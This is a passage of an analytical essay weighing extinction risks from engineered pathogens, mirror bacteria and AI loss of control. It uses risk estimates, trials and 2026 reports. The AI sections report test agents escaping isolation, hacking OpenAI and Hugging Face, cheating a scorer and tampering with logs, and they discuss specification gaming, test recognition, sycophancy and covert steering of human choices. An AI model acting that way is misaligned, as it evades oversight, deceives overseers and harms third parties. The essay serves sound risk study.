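| Chance of an infection, per laboratory-year | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Chance that the infection spreads worldwide | 5% | 60% |
| Chance of a pandemic, per laboratory-year | 0.01% | 0.12% |
| Share of 7 billion people who catch it | 24% | 38% |
| Share of those people who die | 1% | 60% |
| Deaths in the pandemic | 17 million | 1.6 billion |
| Expected deaths, per laboratory-year | 1,700 | 1.9 million |

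The last two rows follow from the inputs. Lipsitch and Inglesby published ranges of 2 million to 1.4 billion deaths and 2,000 to 1.4 million expected deaths. Their 2 million looks like an error for 20 million, since a 0.01% chance of 20 million deaths gives the 2,000 expected deaths they report, while 2 million would give only 200. *Gain-of-Function Research*, a later ethical analysis, repeats the 2 million figure.

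Most of the uncertainty about the chance of a pandemic comes from onward spread, which varies twelvefold between the columns. Uncertainty about the death toll comes mainly from the fatality rate, which varies sixtyfold, and very little from the share of people who catch the virus.

Lipsitch and Inglesby also used records from one American institute, where 3 workers caught infections in 634,500 hours of laboratory work, or about one infection per 100 years of full-time work. Those figures give a 0.05% to 0.6% chance of a pandemic per full-time worker per year.

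Ron Fouchier, who had led one of the ferret experiments, replied in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*. He calculated that his laboratory in Rotterdam would start an outbreak far less often than once in 33 billion years. None of the recorded American infections involved a virus, so he took the rate for viruses to be below one in 70,000 workers per year. He cut this tenfold because his staff handled the virus only inside airtight boxes, and cut it further because they were vaccinated and would take antiviral drugs after an exposure.

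He also divided the chance of onward spread by 100 because a vaccinated and treated worker would shed less virus, by another 100 because the laboratory would quarantine anyone exposed, and by 2 because the virus was adapted to ferrets.

| | Lipsitch and Inglesby | Fouchier | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infection, per laboratory-year | 1 in 500 | Below 1 in 1 million | 2,000-fold |
| Spread beyond the infected worker | 5% to 60% | Below 0.00025% to 0.003% | 20,000-fold |
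| Both, per laboratory-year | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 800 | Below 1 in 400 billion to 1 in 33 billion | 40 million-fold |

(The table assumes ten workers, the number with access to Fouchier's laboratory.) Onward spread therefore accounts for more of the disagreement than the accident rate does.

### Which numbers to believe

Lipsitch and Inglesby, in *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”*, found a basic statistical mistake in Fouchier's starting figure. He had used a rate of 1 in *N* after *N* years without an accident, but, as with the Moon's survival, such a record rules out only rates above about 3 in *N* at 95% confidence. He had also excluded bacterial infections from his count of accidents while including the years people had spent working with bacteria.

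They thought he had counted some protections twice, because many workers in the accident records had already received vaccines and prompt treatment. They called his tenfold reduction for better equipment arbitrary. They estimated that vaccination and antiviral drugs together would make an infected worker perhaps 5 to 8 times less infectious, not 100 times, and only if somebody noticed the infection early.

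Their most important objection was that people can bypass all the safeguards at once. In three recent incidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, staff moved dangerous material out of a secure laboratory because they wrongly believed it was harmless. The people who receive such a sample may have no vaccine, no airtight box and no reason to quarantine.

If Fouchier's precautions worked perfectly except in one accident in a thousand, when somebody carried live virus out by mistake, the original accident rate would produce one unprotected infection every 500,000 laboratory-years. With a 5% to 60% chance of onward spread, a pandemic would occur every 0.8 to 10 million laboratory-years. This risk is a thousand times lower than Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate but 40,000 times higher than Fouchier's. The more effective the safeguards are, the more the total risk depends on how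 often people bypass them.

Fouchier was right that a well-run laboratory is safer than the average one, and Lipsitch and Inglesby agreed that a full assessment should allow for that. Fouchier also thought a death rate of 60% was unrealistic, because doctors miss mild cases, and that a virus adapted to ferrets would probably spread less well in people. His critics pointed out that he had earlier called the virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". The experiments were meant to assess the danger to humans, so if ferrets are a poor guide to people, the research is less valuable as well as less risky.

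Casadevall, Howard and Imperiale (2014) defended the bird flu experiments in *Reply to “Can limited scientific value of potential pandemic pathogen experiments justify the risks?”*. They argued that the experiments had proved that the virus could become transmissible between mammals, which gave governments a reason to prepare. Lipsitch and Inglesby replied that responsible governments should have been preparing anyway, and that funding for such experiments could pay for safer research.

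Fouchier's 33 billion years is not credible as an estimate of the whole risk, because it doesn't account for the mistakes that have caused real incidents. Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate may be much too high for the best laboratories, but it is based on accidents that happened. Even a low rate adds up across laboratories. *Modeling the effects of routine screening* reports that 14 laboratories were working on bird flu viruses of this kind in 2017. If they all continued for a hundred years, Lipsitch and Inglesby's lower rate would give a 13% chance of at least one pandemic, and a rate of 0.1% per laboratory per year would give 75%. Fouchier's rate would give less than 1 in 20 million.

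Ritterson and Casagrande (2017), in *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed To Reduce Risk*, describe how the funding pause led to an official risk assessment, which their own firm carried out, and then to new federal guidance. But *The American Academy of Microbiology discusses gain-of-function research of concern*, a 2023 editorial, says that the controversy "was never resolved" and that Covid-19 revived it.

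### Attacks and the Rees–Pinker bet

Bioterrorism has so far killed few people. Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, cite a list of 42 bioterrorism incidents between 1972 and 2014, many of them hoaxes or threats. The only fatal incident was the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people. States have done more harm. In the Second World War, Japanese biological attacks on Chinese towns caused an average of about 330 casualties each, and one started an outbreak that killed an estimated 30,000 people.

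This record supports Pinker's view that biological weapons are hard to use well, but it is weaker evidence about what people with better tools could do. Some groups have wanted to do far worse. According to Millett and Snyder-Beattie, the Aum Shinrikyo cult sought biological weapons to cause human extinction.

In 2017, Rees bet Pinker that "bioterror or bioerror" would cause a million casualties in a single event within a six-month period starting no later than the end of 2020. UnHerd reports that the stake was $400.

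Covid-19 caused more than enough casualties to meet the terms of the bet between Martin Rees and Steven Pinker, and it began before the deadline. Rees wins if it came from a laboratory accident, and Pinker wins if people caught it naturally from animals. In *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker* (June 2021), Rees discussed whether it was time to name a winner. Matt Ridley, a friend of both men, predicted in The Spectator that the wrong man would probably win and that Rees would pay. Scientists and intelligence agencies still disagree about where the virus came from, so there is no agreed basis for settling the bet.

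A win for Rees would prove that a single mistake can kill millions of people, but a win for Pinker would prove much less. If there had been a 20% chance of such a disaster during the bet, Pinker would still have had an 80% chance of winning. Neither result would be much evidence about extinction, since Covid-19 killed well under 1% of humanity.

### Three estimates of extinction

Millett and Snyder-Beattie used three methods to estimate the chance that an engineered disease would wipe out humanity. They warned that the results were only first guesses.

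In a survey at a 2008 Oxford conference on global catastrophic risks, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 2% from an engineered pandemic and 0.05% from a natural one. Attendees probably worried more about such risks than most people do, and nobody had tested how well they could forecast.

The second method started from the official assessment of American research, which put the yearly chance of an accidental pandemic at 0.002% to 0.1%. Millett and Snyder-Beattie doubled this to include deliberate misuse and multiplied it by four to include research in other countries. They assumed that 1 in 10,000 such pandemics would cause an existential catastrophe, a figure they call "somewhat arbitrary".

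The third method extended a power law from past attacks and wars to ones that would kill more than 5 billion people. For terrorism they assumed one attack a year and a power of 0.5. The chance that an attack kills more than 5 billion is then

(5 billion)^(−0.5) ≈ 0.000014

They assumed a tenth of those attacks would lead to extinction, which gives 1.4 in a million per year. For wars, they used Hanson's power of 0.41 and one new war every two years. They also assumed that biological weapons would be responsible for a tenth of the wars that killed so many, and that a tenth of those would end in extinction.

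| Method | Risk over about a hundred years |
|---|---|
| Survey, engineered pandemic | 2% by 2100 |
| Research accidents and misuse | 0.00016% to 0.008% |
| Power law, terrorism | 0.014% |
| Power law, war | 0.005% |

The highest estimate is more than 12,000 times the lowest. Much of the gap comes from assumptions about how likely a great many deaths are to lead to extinction, which have not been tested by any epidemic. If 1 in 100 research pandemics were existential instead of 1 in 10,000, the second row would become 0.016% to 0.8%, which comes within a factor of three of the survey.

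Survey respondents could allow for weapons that nobody had yet developed, while the other methods rely on existing research, past attacks and past wars. Millett and Snyder-Beattie admit that relying on this evidence leaves out what they consider the main source of future risk, which is that advanced weapons may become much easier to build. They illustrate this worry with Rees's estimate of 50%, but wrongly describe it as the chance of human extinction, when he meant the chance of a severe setback to civilisation.

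The choice of method matters for policy even if people care mainly about the near future. Millett and Snyder-Beattie calculated the cost of saving a year of life by reducing extinction risk, discounting future benefits at 5% a year. Using the survey's estimates, the cost is between $1,300 and $52,000, which compares well with ordinary healthcare in rich countries. Using the research-accident method, the cost is between $330,000 and $16 million, so healthcare saves years of life more cheaply.

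### Mirror life

Human immune systems evolved to fight viruses, so they may offer some protection against an altered influenza virus. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned about mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules found in natural life, against which no living thing may have evolved defenses.

Many of life's molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right gloves. All known organisms build their proteins from "left-handed" parts and their DNA from "right-handed" ones. A mirror bacterium would have the opposite form of all these molecules. It could not evolve from existing life, because evolution works in small steps and could not flip them all at once. But scientists might one day be able to build one.

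Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, argue that a mirror bacterium, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary life, could be extraordinarily dangerous. Immune systems detect germs largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might respond to it weakly or not at all. For the same reason, the viruses that attack ordinary bacteria could not infect it, and many microbes that eat bacteria might not eat it. It could then persist in soil and water and repeatedly infect people, animals and crops. New drugs might protect some patients, but nobody could treat every forest and field.

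Some of the authors had hoped to create mirror life, and most were sceptical of the danger at first. They now say it should not be created unless compelling new evidence shows that it would be safe. This goes much further than Asilomar, where scientists relied on containment. Adamala and colleagues think containment would not be enough, because once one team had built a weakened mirror bacterium, another could fairly easily remove its weaknesses or copy the method.

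As with strangelets, the danger depends on several conditions. Someone would have to build a mirror bacterium, and it would have to escape, find enough food, grow inside many different hosts and kill them. Finding food may be the hardest condition to meet, because much of what ordinary bacteria eat also has a handedness and would be of little use to a mirror bacterium without further engineering. Adamala and colleagues reply that enough food without handedness exists in nature, including inside animals. They call their analysis "necessarily uncertain", and nobody can test all of it safely, because that would require a mirror bacterium.

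The scientists who warned about mirrored life don't predict human extinction. Their worst case is lethal infection in "a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans". The 300-page technical report behind the warning, as quoted in McCarty and Moorhouse's *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*, mentions extinction, but only of vulnerable plants and animals. Still, a germ that lived in the soil and killed crops would avoid the usual limits on an epidemic, so it is a more plausible route to human extinction than a new influenza.

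There is time to decide what to do about mirror life, which Adamala and colleagues thought was at least a decade away. Two of them later estimated 10 to 30 years in Think Global Health's *Mirror life addressing potential biothreat*, and *The story of mirror life* (2025) reports estimates of up to 50 years.

In 2025 scientists met in Paris and Manchester to discuss which research towards mirror organisms to restrict. Few people defended building such an organism, but it was harder to decide how close to one research should be allowed to get. Ting Zhu, a biochemist who makes mirror-image molecules, argued in *Nature* that mirror organisms were too remote a prospect to justify holding back research on the molecules, which could be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. Adamala and colleagues had recommended no new restrictions on most of that research, but they wanted to stop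 anyone from making a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins.

### Whether AI makes it easier

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, now outperform experts on some written tests of biological problem-solving. Rees worries about how many people are able to make a dangerous germ, and that number could grow greatly if the models can also guide beginners through laboratory work.

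Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether language models help novices do laboratory work. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, worked alone for eight weeks on tasks that together resembled the steps for making a virus. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous questions.

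The AI models made no clear difference to the main result. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence of tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without it. With so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

There were signs of a smaller benefit. People with AI got at least slightly further at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. In an unplanned analysis of all the tasks combined, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6. The models often gave wrong answers on the more technical steps, and beginners may not have been able to tell. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

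In Rees's arithmetic, a 1.4-fold increase in the number of capable people would multiply the risk by at most about 1.4, which is a modest change. But the trial tested beginners, and AI might help a trained biologist or a small team more, because they can recognise a bad answer. The trial was also easier in some ways than a real project, because the laboratory was already equipped and nobody had to combine the separate steps.

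The models tested are more than a year old, and nobody seems to have published a comparable trial of newer ones. AI companies regard biological misuse as one of the most important emerging risks from their products, but most public evidence for that comes from written tests and planning exercises. Hong and colleagues caution against using their result as an estimate of the worst that AI could do, but it does show that a model can do very well on written tests without helping beginners much in a laboratory.

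### From a terrible pandemic to extinction

An epidemic that passes only from person to person tends to run out of people to infect. In the simplest textbook model, if each case infects *R* others at the start, the share of people *s* who never catch the disease satisfies

*s* = e^(−*R*(1 − *s*))

When *R* is 2, about 20% of people escape infection. When *R* is 5, which is higher than for most pandemic influenza, 0.7% escape, or about 56 million people out of 8 billion. These figures come from a model in which everyone mixes freely and nobody takes precautions, so more people would probably escape infection in a real epidemic. Some of those infected would also survive.

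Millett and Snyder-Beattie report that the Western Abenaki, a Native American people, lost 98% of their population after European diseases arrived. The same loss worldwide would leave 160 million people alive. They add that no known disease combines the worst features of all the others. Evolution may even select against such a combination, because a germ that kills its hosts quickly has less time to spread. A designer could try to overcome that trade-off, but the germ would keep evolving after its release.

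Extinction would probably require a germ that could reach people without human contact, several germs at once, or damage to the food supply that the survivors could not repair. Laboratory accidents provide little evidence about any of these. Lipsitch and Inglesby's worst case, 1.6 billion deaths, would be the deadliest disaster in history, but most people would survive it. Engineered disease could already plausibly cause a global catastrophe, but the case that it could cause extinction depends mostly on organisms that nobody has made.

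Some of the missing evidence would be fairly easy to collect. Governments could require laboratories to report every infection and the number of hours people spend on each kind of work. Researchers could repeat the AI trial with newer models, more participants and some trained biologists. Adamala and colleagues suggest studying how immune systems respond to individual mirror molecules, which can't reproduce. If those molecules provoked a strong response, much of the reason to fear mirror life would disappear.

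It is harder to find out whether anyone could design a germ that kills everybody, because publishing a detailed answer could be dangerous, as effective altruists told Thorstad. Hong and colleagues faced a milder form of this problem and had experts in biosecurity, virology and national security review the risks before publishing. A similar panel could examine the secret argument that an engineered germ could cause extinction, and report only how convincing it was. Sceptics like Thorstad would still have to trust the panel's judgement, but they would no longer have to rely on the people who raised the alarm.

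## Artificial intelligence: loss of control

The worry about AI is that a machine could notice that people are trying to stop it and plan around them. An engineered germ can't do this, although it can evolve. The loss-of-control argument is about systems that nobody meant to be dangerous, though people may also misuse AI, for example to get help making a virus.

Bostrom's 2002 list included badly programmed superintelligence. That description now looks dated, because nobody programs the aims of a modern AI system. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, give a current version of the argument, which goes roughly like this:

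1. AI systems become more capable than people at most tasks.
2. Their aims come from training, and nobody writes them down or can check them.
3. Almost any aim is easier to achieve with more resources and without being shut down.
4. People lose the power to correct the systems.
5. They never get it back.

The argument needs all five steps. Someone who gave each an even chance, assuming the earlier ones, would put the whole at about 3%.

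Rendall and colleagues point out that the machine need not be conscious or hostile. To have an aim in this sense, it only has to steer reliably towards some result. They quote Stephen Hawking's comparison with someone who has nothing against ants but floods an anthill to build a hydroelectric dam.

### More capable than people

The best-known measure of AI progress comes from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI systems. It estimates how long tasks take a skilled person, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, this "time horizon" rose from a few minutes for GPT-4 in 2023 to at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview in 2026.

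The last figure is only a lower limit, because METR has too few long tasks to measure reliably above 16 hours. The same shortage had already affected its first estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, which was just under five hours with a 95% interval from under two hours to over twenty. The choice of tasks also affects the trend. When METR (2026) enlarged its set in January, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. These changes made progress look faster, although the models were the same. Still, the corrections are much too small to explain a rise from minutes to hours. It is less clear how far success at well-defined tasks carries over to messier work.

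AI research matters most here, because a system that is good at it could help build a better one. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) ask whether this could compress years of progress into months. Their co-authors include two pioneers of current AI methods, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark.

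Much depends on a quantity called *r*, the returns to research effort. In a simple model, the efficiency of AI software, *S*, depends on the total amount of research so far, *R*:

*S* = *R*^*r*

Suppose AI systems do all the research. More efficient software then means more or faster researchers on the same chips, so *R* grows at a rate proportional to *S*. It follows that

growth rate of *S* ∝ *S*^(1 − 1/*r*)

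Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1 and slows down if *r* is below 1, because the difficulty of finding new ideas then grows faster than the workforce. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 from three areas of AI research, though these are very uncertain. In this model, for progress to become ten times as fast, software would have to become about 130 times as efficient if *r* is 1.9, but a million times as efficient if *r* is 1.2.

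The process could also slow down because researchers need computing power for experiments, some tasks may be hard to automate, and training a large model can take three months or more. Chan and colleagues cite *The economics of recursive self-improvement* (July 2026), by the economist Tom Cunningham and others, and accept that the feedback loop is still too weak to sustain an explosion. But they think newer systems are probably approaching the threshold.

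Cunningham also contributed to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026). METR's team spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, they found that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. They were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

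*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) gives several reasons to treat the estimate with caution. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the result properly.

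Anthropic employees who used the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. That sounds hard to square with a 1.9-fold speed-up. The two figures have different baselines, and people are poor judges of their own productivity, but both could be right if AI made 52% of the work twelve times as fast and left the rest unchanged:

1 ÷ (0.48 + 0.52/12) ≈ 1.9

In that case, even infinitely fast AI would raise the speed-up only to about 2.1. That limit may reassure sceptics, but it would also give a company in a race a reason to automate the other half.

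### Aims that nobody wrote down

Developers train AI systems partly by rewarding behaviour they like. They can see what a system does but not why, and many different aims could produce the same behaviour during training, so a system might behave quite differently in a new situation. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, use "specification gaming" for cases where a system satisfies its instructions in a way people didn't intend. A worse case is a "treacherous turn", in which the system behaves well until it is capable enough to do otherwise.

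Developers try to catch bad aims by testing, but models increasingly recognise tests and change their behaviour. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that standard tests recently failed to distinguish ordinary models from one that researchers had trained to be misaligned.

That is a serious weakness in the tests, but it doesn't show that ordinary models have bad aims. They usually do what people ask. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) points to their sycophancy, or habit of flattering and agreeing with users, as the opposite of a machine pursuing its own ends. That is fair, but sycophancy also illustrates the problem, because training produced a habit that nobody had asked for. Developers wanted truthful answers, but people tended to reward pleasant ones.

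Some philosophers hope that a sufficiently intelligent system would work out what is right. Rendall and colleagues reply that this is disputed, and that a system could know what is right without acting on it.

### Keeping resources and avoiding shutdown

A system that pursues a goal is less likely to achieve it if somebody switches the system off. Money, computing power and influence help with almost any goal. Rendall and colleagues therefore expect advanced AI systems with very different goals to seek some of the same things.

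But resources can be useful without being worth the effort of acquiring them. A system asked to book a flight would gain very little by taking over the airline. The argument is much stronger for open-ended aims, where more resources always help. Nobody knows whether training produces such aims, but commercial pressure could make them more likely, since companies want agents that can run long projects without supervision.

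Rendall and colleagues quote a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none. They also cite a 2023 survey in which 40% of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. The survey shows that the worry is common in the field, but not whether it is correct.

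### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents sought resources that nobody had given them. OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit weaknesses in computer systems. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models were running with reduced safeguards and got around the controls that isolated them from the internet. They then broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

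UNDEF's *Investigación sobre el incidente de piratería informática de OpenAI/Hugging Face*, which relays the findings of outside investigators, reports that about 1,200 agents that should have worked separately sent more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised forum, and that about 700 joined the attack. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents found a general way to cheat within four hours, then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept it, and tried to tamper with logs.

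This incident is good evidence for part of the argument, because internet access and concealment were not part of the task but could both help with the score. It shows that current systems can take unauthorised action, cooperate in it and try to hide it, but not that they could end humanity or have any drive to do so. A Hugging Face employee who studied the attack told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

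The outside investigation was also narrow. Three people spent a total of six days at OpenAI and looked mostly at events between 7 and 13 July, a period OpenAI chose. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company had missed or failed to act on several earlier warning signs.

One investigator, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack "a major warning shot" and thought it might be the last. Pistillo and colleagues cite incidents in 2026 at all the leading AI companies, and The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more. As with nuclear near misses, a long list of incidents that ended without disaster can be taken as evidence either that the risk is high or that safeguards work. But the nuclear near misses involved much the same kinds of weapons for decades, while next year's AI systems will probably be more capable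 than the ones people contained this year.

### Losing the power to correct

Rendall and colleagues argue that people might not be able to switch off a superintelligent system, because it could copy itself over the internet, persuade people to leave it running or threaten critical systems. They compare controlling it to small children trying to control an adult. This assumes that the system is already far more capable than people. A less capable system would have more trouble copying itself, because a large model needs a lot of expensive hardware, which the system would have to steal or rent without anyone noticing.

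Pistillo and colleagues at the safety organisation Apollo Research describe a more gradual route, in which companies hand over AI research to AI systems piece by piece until nobody understands it well enough to intervene. A misaligned system could then tamper with the training of its successors, so that they had the same bad aims and greater abilities.

Some of the handover to AI has already happened. Anthropic says that AI wrote more than 90% of the code it was merging by November 2026, and that its AI "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Automated monitors flag about 100,000 records of agent activity a week, or one to two in every thousand, and people review about 50, which is no more than one in a million of all records. The monitors are meant to pick out the suspicious cases, much as a bank's software does with card payments, so this fraction is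 less worrying than it sounds, but people can catch only what the monitors flag.

Competition makes further handovers likely. Anthropic reports that its AI sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for people, so the same work could go up to five times as fast without the waiting.

Pistillo and colleagues report in their detailed account that people still make the most consequential decisions, so they overstate the change when they write in their summary that companies are increasingly handing over decisions about safety and deployment. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) also reports that people still choose research goals and validate the results. That may not last long. In *Automating AI Research*, Clark (2026) estimates at least a 60% chance that, by the end of 2028, an AI system will be able to build its own successor without human involvement.

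Human approval may also be a weaker safeguard than it seems. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which, 86% of the time, people chose the option their AI agent was secretly promoting. That is alarming if they would otherwise have chosen it half the time, but much less so if most would have chosen it anyway.

For now, the danger appears limited. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

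### Whether the loss would be permanent

Pistillo and colleagues classify the 2026 incidents as "bounded" loss of control, which people can contain, though perhaps at great cost. An existential catastrophe would require a loss of control that nobody could ever reverse.

In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon of RAND, an American policy research organisation, studied how AI might cause human extinction through nuclear war, engineered diseases or deliberate heating of the planet with powerful greenhouse gases. They found extinction immensely difficult to bring about by any of these routes, largely because people are so numerous, adaptable and widely dispersed, but they could not rule it out. An AI system would need to aim to cause extinction, control key physical systems, deceive or recruit people, and keep working after its human maintainers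 had died.

The last requirement gives sceptics a strong argument. AI depends on power stations, chip factories and people who repair things. A system that killed those people too early would soon stop working. It would first need robots that could run and replace an entire industrial economy, and people would probably notice them being built.

However, the loss-of-control argument does not require AI to have extinction as an objective. The person who builds Hawking's dam floods the anthill without having any objective concerning ants. A machine could also cause an existential catastrophe without extinction if it kept people alive because it needed their work, but prevented them from ever governing themselves again.

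Human dictatorships have all ended eventually, partly because dictators die. An AI system that could copy and repair itself would not have that weakness. But several AI systems with different aims could restrain one another, as states sometimes do, and people might regain some influence by playing them off against each other. There is very little evidence on whether a loss of control to AI would be permanent, so confidence either way seems misplaced.

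### Gorillas and electricity

No society has built machines more capable than its members, so there is no base rate for what happens when one does. People reason by analogy instead, and their conclusions depend largely on which analogy they choose.

People who fear the worst often compare humans with gorillas, whose survival now depends on human decisions. Extinct human species are a closer comparison. At least four other human species, including the Neanderthals and Denisovans, were alive 100,000 years ago, and all have since disappeared. Sceptics prefer to compare AI with earlier general-purpose technologies, such as writing, steam power and electricity. One well-known list by economists contains 24 such technologies, none of which has destroyed humanity.

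These counts help little in estimating the risk, because Laplace's rule gives very different results depending on which one is used. Four displaced species out of four would imply an 83% chance that the next species to meet a more capable rival disappears, while no catastrophes from 24 technologies would imply a 4% chance that the next technology causes one.

Neither the comparison with a rival species nor the one with earlier technologies is very close. Evolution shaped early humans to compete for food and territory, and the Neanderthals had no control over how those rivals developed, whereas AI developers choose what to build and can test it first. But some AI systems, unlike steam engines, have tried to tamper with records of their own performance. People who think of AI mainly as a product will find the comparison with technologies more relevant, while those who expect it to act for itself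 will prefer the comparison with species.

The political scientist James Fearon asks how people can usefully define a superintelligence they cannot yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues reply that viruses were also hard to conceive of before modern medicine. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the danger is impossible, but it gives no reason to think the danger is likely, since people have also failed to conceive of many things that don't exist.

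### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case for the second comparison in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, because organisations adopt new technology much more slowly than laboratories develop it. They also distinguish capability from power, arguing that no matter how clever a system is, it can do little without access to money, machines and information, and that people decide how much access to give it.

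On this view, a system can be safe even if its aims are wrong. Engineers can limit its access, monitor it and build in ways to stop it, as they do with other things they don't fully trust. A system that badly misunderstood what people wanted would also tend to fail at small jobs before anyone gave it important ones.

The July attack offers some support for this. The agents were running with reduced safeguards, there had been warning signs, and OpenAI eventually contained the agents. The company then published a technical report on what had gone wrong and took measures to stop agents from organising complex cyberattacks on their own, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*. After an accident with a normal technology, engineers should look for the cause and change the system, as OpenAI did.

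But Narayanan and Kapoor rely on companies to use the controls well, and one of the richest companies in the field had failed to do so. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI blamed a failure of alignment as much as one of security. Pistillo and colleagues think the greatest risk of losing control comes from the systems that companies use internally, which the public may never see.

The prediction of slow adoption has held up poorly inside AI companies. According to Chan and colleagues, AI's share of Anthropic's approved code rose from low single digits to over 80% in about 16 months. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that programmers at an AI company are far more willing than most people to adopt AI, and that hospitals and power companies will take much longer. But adoption inside AI companies may matter most for the risk of losing control.

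They also predicted that AI would not greatly outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2026 preprint by Kobi Hackenburg and others, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, which weakens this prediction somewhat. But winning an argument is much easier than getting an engineer to hand over a data centre.

It is also unclear whether the industry will slow down when it sees danger. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a voluntary slowdown. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while President Trump and the head of the chip maker Nvidia disagreed. METR, which was studying Anthropic at the time, found no significant bottlenecks that would stop the company from speeding up further.

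### "No empirical warrant", a year later

In a paper dated 30 November 2025, El Louadi challenges the evidence most directly. He argues that sixty years after the mathematician I. J. Good described an intelligence explosion, nobody has observed any of the things that the catastrophe requires. His claims are specific enough to compare with what happened over the following year.

| Claim in November 2025 | Position in November 2026 |
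|---|---|
| Progress shows no acceleration | Probably no longer true at Anthropic, by METR's estimate |
| Progress depends entirely on resources that people supply | Doubtful, because growth in training compute does not explain Anthropic's acceleration |
| No system shows strategic awareness of its own | Hard to maintain after the July attack, at least for a narrow task |
| No AI system improves itself repeatedly without people | Still true, as far as anyone outside the companies knows |
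| No lethal misalignment | Still true |

Some of his evidence was weak even in 2025. One of his graphs shows smooth progress, but he drew the line by applying a formula that already assumes smooth progress to the growth in computing power, so no sudden break could have appeared. Another graph shows yearly gains on a test called MMLU falling from 16.1 points to 3.6 while spending rose. The maximum score is 100%, so a model that already gets 90% can't gain another 16 points however good it is.

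The sixty years are also weak evidence. For most of that time no computer could do any AI research, so the feedback loop could not have started, and the relevant record is perhaps two or three years long.

El Louadi also thinks that talk of extinction serves the AI companies, because it makes their products sound powerful and distracts people from surveillance, lost jobs and concentrated wealth. Anthropic certainly has an interest in impressing investors, since it was preparing to sell its shares to the public when METR's report came out. But according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR found that the company's public report had understated the acceleration, which a company trying to exaggerate would be unlikely to do. People can also worry about both extinction and the concentration of power, as Chan and colleagues do.

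He was right about the most important row in the table, since nothing in 2026 came close to killing everyone. The argument now has some evidence behind it, but mainly for its early steps and very little for the last one.

### What would change minds

Some people have already changed their views. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had long expected gradual progress that people could make safe, said in September that he now saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control very soon. METR's result also surprised some people who were already worried. Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

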